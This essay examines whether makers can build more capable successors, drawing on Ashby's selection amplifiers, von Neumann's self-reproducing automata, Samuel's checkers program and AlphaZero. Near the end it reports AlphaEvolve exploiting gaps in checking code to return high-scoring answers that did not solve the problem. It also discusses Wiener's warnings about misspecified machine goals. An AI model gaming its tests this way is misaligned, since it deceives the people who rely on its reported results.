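# Can a less capable group build a more capable successor? The limits of amplifying intelligence

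## The question and the old claim that nothing can make its better

Intelligence amplification is any process that turns a modest amount of intelligence into more intelligent behaviour than its makers could produce themselves. The idea took its modern form in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which developed in the 1940s and 1950s. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of the field, argued in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) that people of ordinary ability could build a machine to solve problems beyond the human intellect. The paper opens the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* in Roger Conant's 1981 collection of Ashby's writings.

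A successor is whatever a maker produces to do the maker's work. It can be a machine, a later version of a system, a child, a pupil, an institution or a later generation. Can a successor be more capable than its makers, and if so, what limits the process?

### The intuition and the argument from design

Many people find it obvious that a less capable group cannot build a more capable successor. In *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2001) describes a "top-down" view of creation, on which only something big and clever can make anything, and what it makes is always lesser. The view is supported with examples such as horseshoes not making blacksmiths and pots not making potters. But horseshoes and pots don't make anything, so these examples don't show what a moderately able maker could do.

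The argument from design, which infers a divine designer from the order of nature, relies on the same intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* quotes the version in David Hume's dialogues of 1779. The speaker argues that nature fits means to ends as human artefacts do, only far better, and that like effects have like causes. He concludes that nature's maker resembles a human mind, but with larger faculties, "proportioned to the grandeur of the work". The resemblance alone supports only a maker somewhat like us. To show that the maker is greater than us, he also needs the premise that a greater work takes a greater maker. The unsigned introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* connects the argument to machines, saying that it relies on the supposedly self-evident truth that a machine cannot show more design than its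 designer put into it.

If nothing can make its better, the same limit applies to the maker, so every ability now in the world must have existed, in full, in whatever came first. A theist can accept that, and the argument from design reaches roughly the same conclusion. Anyone who doesn't think a mind was there at the start has to accept that better things sometimes come from worse ones. Dennett quotes the science writer William Poundstone, who pointed out that crediting *Hamlet* to Shakespeare only moves the problem back a step, because Shakespeare too must ultimately have arisen from a uniform early universe.

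Darwin took the first option. Robert Beverley MacKenzie, an early critic writing anonymously in 1868, complained that the theory put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of "Absolute Wisdom", so that one could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. MacKenzie thought this absurd, but Dennett thinks it is true and an accurate summary of the theory. In a later paper, *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett (2009) compares it to the mathematician Alan Turing's similar inversion, that a machine can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

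People tend to confuse MacKenzie's complaint, which is about knowledge, with the intuition that nothing can make its better, which is about rank. An engineer can understand a crane completely and still be unable to lift what it lifts, so a maker with full knowledge can produce something that outdoes the maker. Natural selection is the more radical case because it produced organisms without understanding them or ranking above them.

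Ashby argued against this intuition in the case of machines, saying that a designer's small choice can start a much larger process of selection. He imagined a critic who reasons that, because a designer makes the machine, it "can select only what he has made it to select", and so can do no more than the designer can. Ashby granted that this objection was plausible.

The critic's claim seems plausible partly because "made it to select" is ambiguous, as a thought experiment of Dennett's shows. Dr Frankenstein builds a creature called Spakesheare, which types out a play called *Spamlet*. If Frankenstein stored the finished text in the creature's memory, then he wrote the play. But if he gave it only a stock of invented memories, a desire to write and some machinery for trying out ideas and discarding most of them, then the creature does most of the work of selecting that text from all the possible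 ones. Frankenstein cannot claim credit for that work unless he foresaw every step. The critic's conclusion therefore holds for the stored text but not for the creature that searches, and nearly all the interesting cases are closer to the second case.

### Three counterexamples, and what each leaves open

Evolution produced human minds without having a mind itself. If the biology is right, this refutes the claim that only a greater mind can produce a mind. It does not show that a lesser mind can produce one, because natural selection is not a designer at all. Its search also took far more time than human designers have. Dennett calls the search "breathtakingly inefficient" and says that it worked because living things kept, copied and reused whatever it happened to find.

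Parents of average ability sometimes have brilliant children. Here the makers do have minds, and they produce a better one, but they do not design the child in any useful sense. They pass on genes shaped over a very long history, and schools and libraries contribute much of the rest. Very able parents also have children less able than themselves, so one brilliant child is poor evidence that a generation can raise the average of the next.

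Programs beat their programmers at games. *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (Scientific American, February 1950) allowed that a chess machine might well defeat the person who designed its program. While Conant's collection was in preparation, a program defeated the world backgammon champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, in 1997, and as Dennett points out, neither Murray Campbell nor anyone else on the IBM team could have won such a game. The team had given Deep Blue much of its chess knowledge in advance, but Kasparov got his from coaches, opponents and books, and nobody credits his coaches with his wins.

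I think the games show that people can build a machine that outperforms them, at least where rules determine exactly who has won. Dennett's other example goes a little further, because no rule determines which music is better. David Cope's program EMI composed imitations of Bach and Mozart that were, in Dennett's judgement, better than Cope's own and good enough to fool professors of music. Neither case shows a machine surpassing its makers across a broad range of tasks. Deep Blue played better chess than its makers but did nothing else better, including building chess computers.

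### What "more capable" means

Capability is how well an agent does across a stated range of tasks, so a successor is more capable only relative to such a range. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, traces the habit of treating intelligence as a single substance, which comes in larger and smaller amounts, to cases like that of parent and child, where the parent seems to know everything the child knows and more. Few other comparisons are so clear-cut. If a new system beats its makers at nine tasks out of ten and fails badly at the tenth, whether it is more capable depends on how much the tenth matters.

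Ashby avoided the question of what intelligence really is by treating problem-solving as selection, or picking something that works out of everything one might answer or do. Part of that job can be measured, because picking one of N equally likely items is a selection of log₂ N bits. If a coin lies in one of eight closed boxes, each yes-or-no answer can halve the boxes that remain, so three answers are enough to find it and the selection is three bits. Picking one item in a thousand is about ten bits, and one in a million about twenty. Poundstone put the odds against a monkey typing *Hamlet* by accident at 50 multiplied by itself 150,000 times, which makes the play a selection of about 850,000 bits from all the texts of its length.

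Bits do not measure whether a choice was good. Choosing an empty box is also a three-bit selection. This is why the cybernetician Klaus Krippendorff, in *Intelligence Amplification*, defines the process as an increase in the power of *appropriate* selection beyond the intelligence of the system that controls it. Bits also do not measure effort. Someone who opens the boxes one at a time may need seven tries to learn what three good questions would have revealed.

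Doing the same thinking faster is also different from judging better. In *Self-improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) imagines a program with exactly human abilities and supposes that ten years of falling computer prices make it a thousand times faster. It would read a book in a second and produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks, but the slower version could eventually reach all the same conclusions. Under a deadline, speed can partly make up for weaker judgement. Kasparov could ignore large parts of the game that Deep Blue had to examine move by move, but the machine was fast enough to win on a chess clock. Anyone who claims that a successor is more capable should therefore state how much time each side gets.

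### Three kinds of maker

A single designer gives the simplest comparison: set the designer and the successor the same tasks and see who does better.

A successor can be more capable than the group that built it by two standards. It may outdo each member working alone, or it may outdo all the members working together, which is much harder. A calculator that outdoes each clerk in an office, for example, may not outdo all of them together. The group may also be more capable than any of its members. Hall argues that this is true of science, where each researcher forgets, ages and dies while the community goes on learning, apparently without an upper bound. If he is right, every person who helped build a successor may be less capable than it, even if the group as a whole is not.

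A generation makes the next one by having children and teaching them, mostly without specifying what it wants. A fair comparison between generations has to use whole populations or their averages, and separate what the children inherit from what they learn. Engineers can use this method too. In 1950, Turing proposed programming something like a child's mind and educating it, instead of writing an adult mind line by line.

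### Four questions to ask of each

For any of these makers, we can ask whether a more capable successor is possible at all, what resources building it would take, whether the successor could repeat the step, and what would get worse elsewhere. Much of the disagreement about intelligence amplification comes from people answering one of these questions as if it were another.

Possibility is the easiest to establish, because one clear case disproves the claim that something can never happen. It is also the least informative, because a method can be possible and still be useless in practice if it would take a billion years of trials to succeed.

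Turing proposed a child machine partly to save labour. He estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might take fifty years to program a whole adult mind. Hall calculates that bringing up a child machine would take a fraction of one adult's time for twenty years, less than one per cent of that labour. This saves labour only if the child machine is itself easy to program, and Turing was guessing when he hoped that a child's brain contains little mechanism.

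Building one successor does not ensure that later ones will be more capable. Hall supposes that humans can eventually build an artificial mind equal to their own. That mind could then build another equal, and so on, but capability would never increase. (Chimpanzees, he adds, could not build even the first equal.) Sceptics called the belief in a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". For successors to keep improving, each has to be better at designing successors, and skill at chess or music does not obviously help with that.

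When a system is judged on a narrow range of tasks, its losses on other tasks are easy to miss. Tooby's "iron law" is that a program which makes its owner intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. Hall reports a related argument from machine learning that faster learning requires stronger assumptions, which narrow what a system can learn. Tooby concludes that there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence, but his short essay offers no measurements, and the law alone does not establish this conclusion. A general learner might do slightly worse than specialists at every task and still be worth having. He also allows that bundling many specialised programs can widen the range of things the whole does well, though some blind spots will always remain. The difficulty then lies in the bundling, because something has to decide which program to trust on each problem.

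Selection comes first among the mechanisms because the others depend on it. It is followed by machines that build machines, the pooling of many minds, accumulated culture and repeated redesign, and then by the biological limits and routes: evolution, larger brains and selection among offspring.

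## Selecting what you could not design

Ashby opened *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* by comparing thought with muscle. He supposed that the Romans, who often faced jobs that took extreme strength, sometimes considered breeding stronger slaves. He thought this plan misdirected, because the great gain came only when James Watt's steam engine let people use power already in nature. A workman's muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower, but he now has a thousand horsepower available. Ashby calculated that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would let a person bring an IQ of a million to a problem.

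That number is meaningless because IQ scores only rank people against each other. His evidence for a ceiling on human intellect, that nobody scores above 200, has a similar weakness. On the usual scale, a score of 200 should occur about once in 80 billion people, so we would not expect to find one whatever the biological limits are. The comparison still works without the numbers. Breeding, which today would include selecting among embryos, improves the muscle itself, while an engine makes the muscle's strength almost irrelevant.

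### A small choice that sets off a larger one

Ashby thought that producing ideas was the trivial part of intelligence. A child might doodle "cos²x + sin²x = 1" by accident. The equation has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 signs, writing it is a selection of about 73 bits. Ashby calculated in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* that if the left and right turns of colliding air molecules are read as a code, the molecules in every cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. They spell out "cos²x + sin²x = 2" just as often. A child who learns some mathematics becomes less productive in this sense, because they stop writing the false versions.

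If selecting is the hard part, we have to answer the critic from the previous section, who objected that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. Ashby replied by comparing this objection to an older one. Medieval engineers, who understood levers, cogs and pulleys, must often have said that no machine worked by a man could put out more work than he put in. Yet one stoker shovelling coal keeps every wheel in a factory turning. He breaks no law of physics, because the process has two stages. He uses his own energy to lift the coal into the furnace, and the burning coal then supplies the energy that drives the wheels. The two amounts of energy are largely independent, because the heat a shovelful of coal can release doesn't make it harder to lift.

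A designer can do the same with selection by choosing what will do most of the selecting. A gardener picks a sieve, which separates the stones from the soil. A firm's directors appoint a personnel manager, who chooses the staff. In Ashby's numerical example, a man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby called a device a selection amplifier if it selects over a greater range than its designer covered in specifying it.

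The telephone example is weaker than it looks. The secretary doesn't know that the caller was hesitating between two plumbers, so to the secretary the name "Green" already selects one entry from 50,000, and all that remains is to look it up in the directory. A better example would be a caller who asks for any plumber able to come within the hour. The caller can't name the right plumber in advance but can easily tell whether one has turned up.

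### Selection by veto

Ashby's design also starts from a test that the answer must pass. The designer couples a device, S, to the part of the world with the problem, X, so that each affects the other. The designer builds S to come to rest only when a signal from X shows that the wanted condition holds. Until then, S keeps disturbing X. The pair can stay still only if both parts are at rest, so each part has, in Ashby's phrase, a power of veto over the resting states of the other. The only lasting states of X are therefore the ones that pass the test. The designer chooses the test, and S then rejects the states that fail it without further input from the designer.

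Ashby's method closely parallels the use of an engine. An engineer who wants to raise ore up a mine shaft finds a process that will run down by itself, such as burning fuel, and connects it to the ore so that the ore must rise as the process runs. In Ashby's method, the system keeps changing while the problem is unsolved and can rest only when it is solved, so the system's natural tendency to come to rest leads it to a solution.

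Ashby had already built a small version, the Homeostat, from four boxes of electrical components that acted on each other through feedback. It counted as stable when its four needles stayed at their central positions. If a bystander reset the connections and made it unstable, the machine tried new settings from a table of random numbers until it was stable again. He had supplied about 300,000 combinations without working out which ones would restore stability. Picking one of 300,000 is a selection of about 18 bits, or fewer when several combinations would have worked. The Homeostat also chose only among settings of parts it already had, so it doesn't answer the mathematician John von Neumann's question of how complicated a machine must be to build one more complicated than itself.

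Ashby proved that if the system settles, it settles in a state that passes the test, but he didn't prove that it will settle. In *Design for a Brain* he claimed that all isolated systems of this determinate kind move towards equilibrium. An online notebook on his work, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, gives the counterexample of some chaotic systems, which wander over essentially all their possible states and never settle. The search will also never end if no state passes the test.

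Ashby hoped to use the method on society. His sample test required a stable organisation with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. In this case X is the real economy, so people would have to live through every state that S rejected.

### Where the extra selection comes from

Four years earlier, in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952), Ashby had asked where a machine could get better moves than its designer knows. Suppose a mediocre player writes rules for choosing moves. The rules express a mediocre player's idea of a good move, so they exclude the best moves, which look bad to him. Ashby concluded that the moves have to come from a source that doesn't share the designer's prejudices, such as a random one, and that the machine should keep or drop them according to results. (A machine can also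 beat its designer by following his rules without slips and looking further ahead, which is nearer to how Deep Blue won.)

When Ashby presented this idea at one of the Macy conferences, where early cyberneticians developed their field, the engineer Julian Bigelow objected that randomness adds no information. He was right about the random source. The motions of air molecules, read as symbols, would produce true and false equations alike, so nobody could learn trigonometry from them. Randomness isn't necessary either, because a counter that went through every legal move in order would also reach moves the designer would have excluded.

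The new information comes from the machine's wins and losses, which reveal things about chess that its designer may not have known. The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* draws the same conclusion from the 1952 paper, that the machine's true designer is both the person who designed it and the environment that sends it information.

But the information arrives slowly. One result carries at most one bit, and only when success and failure are equally likely. If one random change in a thousand is an improvement, almost every result is a predictable "reject", so the average result carries about a hundredth of a bit. Finding the one good change in a thousand, a selection of about ten bits, then takes on the order of a thousand trials. Bigelow's objection therefore draws attention to how many results the machine will need, but it doesn't show that a machine cannot outplay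 its designer.

### What the search costs

Ashby devoted the second half of his 1956 paper to this problem. He imagined a solution with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. The amount of searching needed to find it depends almost entirely on what the test can measure.

| What the test judges | Trials or answers needed | Time at one a second |
|---|---|---|
| Only complete combinations | up to 10²⁰⁰⁰ | about 10¹⁹⁹³ years |
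| Each component separately | up to 100,000 | a little over a day |
| Whether the solution lies in a given half of the possibilities | about 6,644 | under two hours |

A lock with four ten-digit dials shows the difference. A thief may need 10,000 attempts to open it, but at most 40 if each dial clicks at its correct digit. In general, *n* components with *k* values each have *k*ⁿ combinations, but only *k* × *n* values to try if each component can be tested separately.

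The last row is the theoretical minimum, reached by halving the possibilities each time, as with the coin in the eight boxes. It is log₂ 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1,000 × log₂ 100, which is also the number of binary digits needed to write down the solution. To reach this minimum, the searcher needs answers about whole regions of possibilities, which a test that only passes or fails finished designs cannot provide.

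Faster trials hardly help with the first row. A device that tested a million combinations every microsecond would still need about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years. But a model can make a moderately long search practical. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams used the irregular motion of Uranus to search for an unknown planet with pencil and paper. They found Neptune in a few months, while a telescope search might have taken a lifetime. A model saves time if translating the problem into it, searching within it and translating the answer back take less time in total than searching the real thing. It also has to be accurate, and nobody has a model of an economy as good as Newton's model of the planets.

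Constraints reduce the number of possibilities. Four separate chair legs could move in 24 independent ways, but joined in a chair they can move in only six. Ashby's chess example unintentionally shows how large the effect can be. He supposed that each side had ten pieces with about six moves each, and estimated that a machine checking a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to examine the next two moves for each side. He seems to have multiplied as if all ten pieces moved on every turn. Only one piece moves per turn, so each turn has about 60 options, four turns have about 13 million sequences, and the same machine would finish in about 13 seconds.

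Continuity also helps, because when a small change in a design produces a small change in the result, a searcher can tell from a few samples which way to go. Ashby's example was aircraft design, where engineers can move fairly directly towards the best shape except near critical values such as the speed of sound, where behaviour changes abruptly. In chess, moving a rook one square can completely change the value of a position. He therefore thought chess was a misleading test for a mechanical brain, since most natural problems are smoother. A searcher can also use knowledge from similar problems to rule out places to look. In his toy grid, a random search took about 3.6 trials to find an acceptable square, and knowing how the squares were arranged cut this to 2.4.

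Whether a real problem is closer to the first row of the table or the second depends on how far its parts can be judged independently. Ashby expected that social and economic systems would often break up, at least temporarily, into parts that don't affect each other, but he admitted nobody had adequately explored the question. His sample questions for an economic planner were about the best ratio of coal to oil, the annual investment in heavy industry and the wage gap between skilled and unskilled workers. The best answer to each plausibly depends on the other two.

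### When a good answer and a plausible one look alike

The method assumes that something can recognise success. The blog essay *the legend of john henry's cerebellum* reads Ashby as showing that people can build a machine to solve problems they can't solve themselves, as long as they can recognise a solution. For many problems this is easy. Someone who could never factor a large number can check proposed factors by multiplying them, and a patient can tell that the pain has stopped without understanding the drug.

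When good candidates are rare, even a slightly unreliable test can pass mostly bad ones. Suppose one candidate in a million is good, and the test passes every good candidate but also one bad candidate in a thousand. Out of a million candidates, it will pass the good one and about a thousand bad ones, so the first candidate to pass has roughly a one in a thousand chance of being good. Searching longer doesn't improve these odds. Finding the good candidate requires about twenty bits of selection, and the test provides only about ten. If the source of candidates also learns from the test results, it will produce more of whatever passes, including answers that are merely plausible.

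A test can also be accurate and still leave out something its makers care about. A government that conscripted the unemployed and stopped recording assaults could report meeting two of Ashby's three conditions. He noted that how much such a list selects depends on the conditions one might have named but didn't, and in this example those omitted conditions matter more than the listed ones.

*The legend of john henry's cerebellum* argues that evolution has made the human brain a very powerful detector of wrongness, better than anything that currently runs on silicon, and predicts that the management problems of large organisations will stay intractable for AI. Human judgement may be the best test available, but it is slow. At an hour per verdict, the 100,000 trials of Ashby's component search would take one person about fifty working years. People are also often poor judges of strategies whose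 results appear only a decade later, so the prediction may hold partly because human judgement fails on such problems too.

### A checkers program that beat its author

Checkers has the clear test that management lacks. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel of IBM reported that eight to ten hours of machine time was enough for a program to learn to play better than the person who wrote it. The program looked several moves ahead, scored each resulting position, and chose its move on the assumption that the opponent would make the best reply. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as the balance of pieces and how freely each side could move. Samuel supplied 38 features besides the balance of pieces, and the program used 16 of them at a time. He didn't tell it how much each of these features mattered, or even whether it was good or bad.

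The program searched for the weights by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha failed several times, usually three, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's weights, in case the search was stuck at a setting that was better than similar ones but not the best.

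Samuel saw a logical difficulty in this, because the program could judge whether Alpha had reached a better position only by using the scoring formula it was supposed to be improving. He reasoned that the formula matters less the further ahead the program looks, since a crude count of pieces, though a poor guide to the next move, is a fair guide to who is winning many moves later. So the program compared the score it had given a position with the score it reached by looking ahead from the following one. If the later score was higher, it gave more weight to the features that had favoured the position and less to those that had counted against it. This gave the program feedback on almost every move instead of once per game. It also adjusted each feature's weight according to that feature's own record, which is much closer to Ashby's search by components than to testing whole combinations.

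Samuel still fixed the program's purpose himself, by having it always treat having more pieces than its opponent as good. He wrote that if a programmer reversed the sign of that one term, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only make it better at that. He also found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own features, and could not define some of the concepts that expert players seemed to use. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) reported a much stronger program that still could not outplay checkers masters, who were much harder to beat than Samuel had been. Samuel had chosen a game partly because games have definite, known rules. He said many economically important problems lack such rules, and those were the problems Ashby most wanted to solve.

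### Samuel and Wiener on what the machine adds

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, thought that Samuel's success was a warning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. The checkers program beat its programmer with tactics he had not foreseen, so in Wiener's view the programmer no longer had fully effective control of it. A machine can also act faster than people can understand what it is doing. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner might be bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games could win on points while destroying everything its country cared about. Wiener wrote that people therefore have to be sure that the purpose they put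 into a machine is the one they really want.

Samuel answered in *Science* that September. As quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, except when it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

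They were partly talking about different things. Samuel was right that his program had no purpose of its own and followed its instructions. But he had given it the rules, the features and the test, not the winning moves, which he could not have found himself. His reply also doesn't address the bottle factory, where the machine does exactly what its owner told it to do and still ruins the owner. Samuel's own example of give-away checkers illustrates the same problem.

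Samuel didn't change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he called Wiener's later worry about automation an almost paranoid obsession and Wiener's fears largely unjustified. Computers had indeed done far more good than harm by then. But Wiener had warned about machines that search for their own strategies, and few computers did that in 1981, so their record is weak evidence about whether he was right.

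### Self-play and machine-checked answers

Samuel's method achieved much more once programs could form their own features. In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that started from random play and learned without any human games. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search used those suggestions to look ahead, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training adjusted the network to better match the search's moves and the actual winner, which improved the next search. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol the year before.

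Later in 2017, AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, it won 28 and drew the rest. Some chess experts complained that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but in a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

Bigelow's objection looks stronger here, because a program that plays only itself gets no information from the outside world. Every verdict follows from rules the programmers wrote, so those rules already implied the best moves, as axioms imply theorems. But the programmers didn't know what the rules implied, and working it out took an enormous amount of computing. Self-play can therefore make a machine far more capable than its makers without any new information, but only where the makers can write down rules that determine every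 outcome.

Many problems in mathematics and programming are also like this. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a computer program, tests each new version automatically and builds on the ones that score best. One result was a procedure for multiplying two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and the method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Finding the procedure was hard, but anyone can check it by multiplying out the algebra. The company reported that, across about fifty open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known answer in about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth.

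AlphaEvolve's developers said its main limitation was that it needs an automatic test, and writing a good one proved difficult even in mathematics. When the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues tried the system on a larger set of problems later in 2025, they found it very good at exploiting gaps in the checking code. If the code was too lenient about approximate solutions, for instance, AlphaEvolve could return high-scoring answers that didn't solve the problem, and the mathematicians had to rewrite the test.

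## Machines that build more complicated machines, and what their makers can know

Samuel's checkers program improved its own weights, but people built the computer that ran it. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine more complicated than itself. He pointed out that two opposite answers both seem obvious. The philosopher Arthur Burks edited the lectures and published them after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966).

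Living things routinely produce others like themselves, and today's organisms descend from vastly simpler ones. In factories, though, complication seems to decrease at each step, since a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. Any machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, plus rules for carrying out the work, so it would have to contain more than it produces.

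Von Neumann used "complication" to mean the difficulty and intricacy of what an object can do, which is close to capability. But when he needed a number, he counted parts, and an object with more parts isn't always more capable.

### A description that is both read and copied

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts, which it could pick up and join. He needed only about a dozen kinds of part, including switches, rigid girders, muscles that contract, and devices that weld or cut connections. The choice of parts is partly a matter of common sense. If each part can already do what a whole organism does, there is nothing left to explain, and if the parts are single atoms, the problem becomes one of chemistry.

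His design has three working units and a description. The constructor, A, builds any machine from its description, which is coded as a chain of girders. The copier, B, duplicates any such chain without interpreting it. The controller, C, switches the other two on and off. If φ(X) is the description of a machine X, the complete system is A + B + C together with φ(A + B + C).

To reproduce, the machine uses C to control the other two units. C first has B copy the description, then has A build a new A + B + C from one of the copies. Finally, C attaches another copy to the new machine and releases them together, so the child can reproduce in the same way. A uses up the copy it reads, so B has to make enough copies for the parent to keep one. None of the three units can reproduce by itself. Von Neumann avoided circularity by specifying A, B and C to work on any description, and only then giving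 them their own.

If the description had to include instructions for building itself, those instructions would need a description too, and so on without end. The machine avoids this by copying the description without carrying out its instructions. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, compares the two uses of the description with what happens in a cell, which translates its genes into proteins and separately copies its DNA for its offspring. Von Neumann described this arrangement several years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

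This machine differs from a photocopier because it reads the description. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) argues that measuring the information in an actual run is not enough to tell construction from copying. The difference is that a constructor would have built a different machine if the description had been different.

### How a child can be more complicated than its parent

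Von Neumann used this fact to explain how complication can grow. He added a device, D, which has no role in reproduction and could do anything. Suppose an accident changes the description of D into that of another device, D′. The parent still has D, but its child has D′ and the description of D′, so later generations inherit the change. If the accident had altered D itself instead, the child would not have inherited the change. An accident to A, B or C, or to their descriptions, usually leaves the parent or the child unable to reproduce.

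D′ can be more complicated than D, so a machine can build one more complicated than itself. The extra complication comes from the accident, and most accidents are harmful. For the lineage to become more capable, something also has to remove the failures, as selection did in Ashby's machines.

A parent can also build a device that it lacks. Von Neumann's example was a machine made only of A, B and C, carrying a description that includes D. Its child has a working D. If D is a calculator, the child can do sums that its parent could not, even though the parent had the plan for the calculator.

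Von Neumann's machine would probably not evolve if someone built it. In 1952 and 1953 he worked on a second version, set in a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change state by a fixed rule that depends on their neighbours. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) points out that this grid has no source of random variation. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, adds that such machines can't maintain or repair themselves, so a neighbour can easily disrupt them. He calls them "evolutionary non-starters". Later evolving programs, such as those in the simulation Tierra, lasted longer because the designers stopped them from overwriting each other's memory, but most artificial systems of this kind soon stop producing anything new. Rocha replies that the brittleness belongs to particular computer versions, and that the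 same logic works in living cells, whose genetic code has built-in redundancy.

### The threshold von Neumann proposed

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves. Above that size, they can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so, and the process could become "explosive". He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts, but said he had no good estimate.

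Von Neumann also said that nobody yet knew what complication was or how to measure it, and he never defined it formally. Without a definition, nobody can calculate a threshold in complication. Barry McMullin, a researcher in artificial life, emphasised the lack of a definition in a 2000 review. He argued that von Neumann's real problem was how complexity can grow by evolution, and that self-reproduction was only part of the answer.

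Von Neumann's design shows only that a large enough machine need not degenerate, not that every smaller one must. Crystals grow by repeating their own structure, and in 1984 Christopher Langton designed a small loop of cells that copies itself with far less machinery than von Neumann's. Von Neumann had excluded cases like crystals by requiring that a true self-reproducer also be able to pass on mutations. According to *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, Langton's loop fails this test. So if there is a threshold, it is for passing on mutations, and simple copying can happen well below it.

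Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, replaced complication with "generation rank", a defined measure of a machine's ability to reproduce. Roughly, a machine that can build nothing has the lowest rank, a machine that can build only that one ranks a step higher, and so on. They proved that in most cases a child's rank is lower than its parent's, and that a lineage can avoid this decline only if the machine that starts it has at least a certain rank.

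Such a threshold exists when there are only finitely many designs. If there are 50, for example, and some machine can start a lineage of 51, at least one design must appear twice, so the lineage can repeat the same loop forever. From the rank, Kabamba and colleagues also derived the minimum information needed to specify a machine whose descendants won't degenerate. But generation rank measures only reproduction, so a machine that did nothing except copy itself would pass the threshold, while a supercomputer that could build nothing would have the lowest rank.

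A test of the theory used a simulated two-jointed robot arm that assembles another arm from its components. Each arm placed the parts slightly wrong, which made the next arm less accurate, and after some generations reproduction failed. When the arms could sense and correct their errors, the decline stopped.

Digital machines can avoid this build-up more easily because they round small errors away at every step. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) describes a self-reproducing network of simple artificial neurons. One generation takes about 96 billion steps, each with about 470 million signals. A signal goes wrong only if noise shifts it by more than half a unit. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 units, that threshold is ten standard deviations away, and the chance that the whole generation runs without an error is over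 99.9 per cent.

A group of machines may be able to reproduce even if none of them can do so alone. *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (2018) extends the theory to machines that build together, and defines a set of machines as self-replicating if it can produce the same set again from some supply of resources. For example, a well-equipped workshop might be able to make another workshop, even though a lathe can't make another lathe by itself.

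### How much one program can put into another

Von Neumann's argument about machine tools, that a builder must contain a complete description of what it builds, has a precise version for programs. An object's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a very short description, while a record of a million coin tosses almost always needs about a million bits.

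A program that takes no input and prints an object is itself a description of that object. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the object's shortest description can't be longer than 1,000 bits, apart from a constant that depends on the programming language. So a program with no outside input can't print a successor whose shortest description is much longer than its own.

Repeating the process hardly helps. If each program prints the next, we can specify the millionth by giving the first program and the number one million. That number takes about 20 bits, plus a few to mark where it ends, so a million generations can add only a few dozen bits.

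This does not prove the old claim that nothing can make something better than itself, because description length ignores how long a program takes to run. A short program can be extremely capable if it has enough computing power. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible game to its end would fit on a few pages, although no computer could finish the search. One of the simple computers that Turing defined, with only five internal states and two symbols, can run for 47,176,870 steps and then stop. The search for the longest such run is known as the busy beaver problem, and the maximum grows faster than any program can calculate as states are added. The forum post *You Gotta Be Dumb to Live Forever* calls this maximum the Busy Beaver Limit and contrasts it with von Neumann's threshold, which is a minimum. A limit on description length therefore limits what a program can do,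 but it is far too high to matter in practice.

A parent can also do long calculations in advance and give its child the results. For example, a program could spend years working out the best move in every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, then print a second program that looks the answers up. Such tables exist and fill many terabytes. The child's shortest description is hardly longer than its parent's, because running the parent would reproduce the child. But in a timed game the child would play these endings perfectly, while its parent would run out of time on the first move.

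Real makers also give their machines information from outside, such as text and measurements. Adding description length is easy. A program that records a thousand coin tosses gains about a thousand bits but no useful ability.

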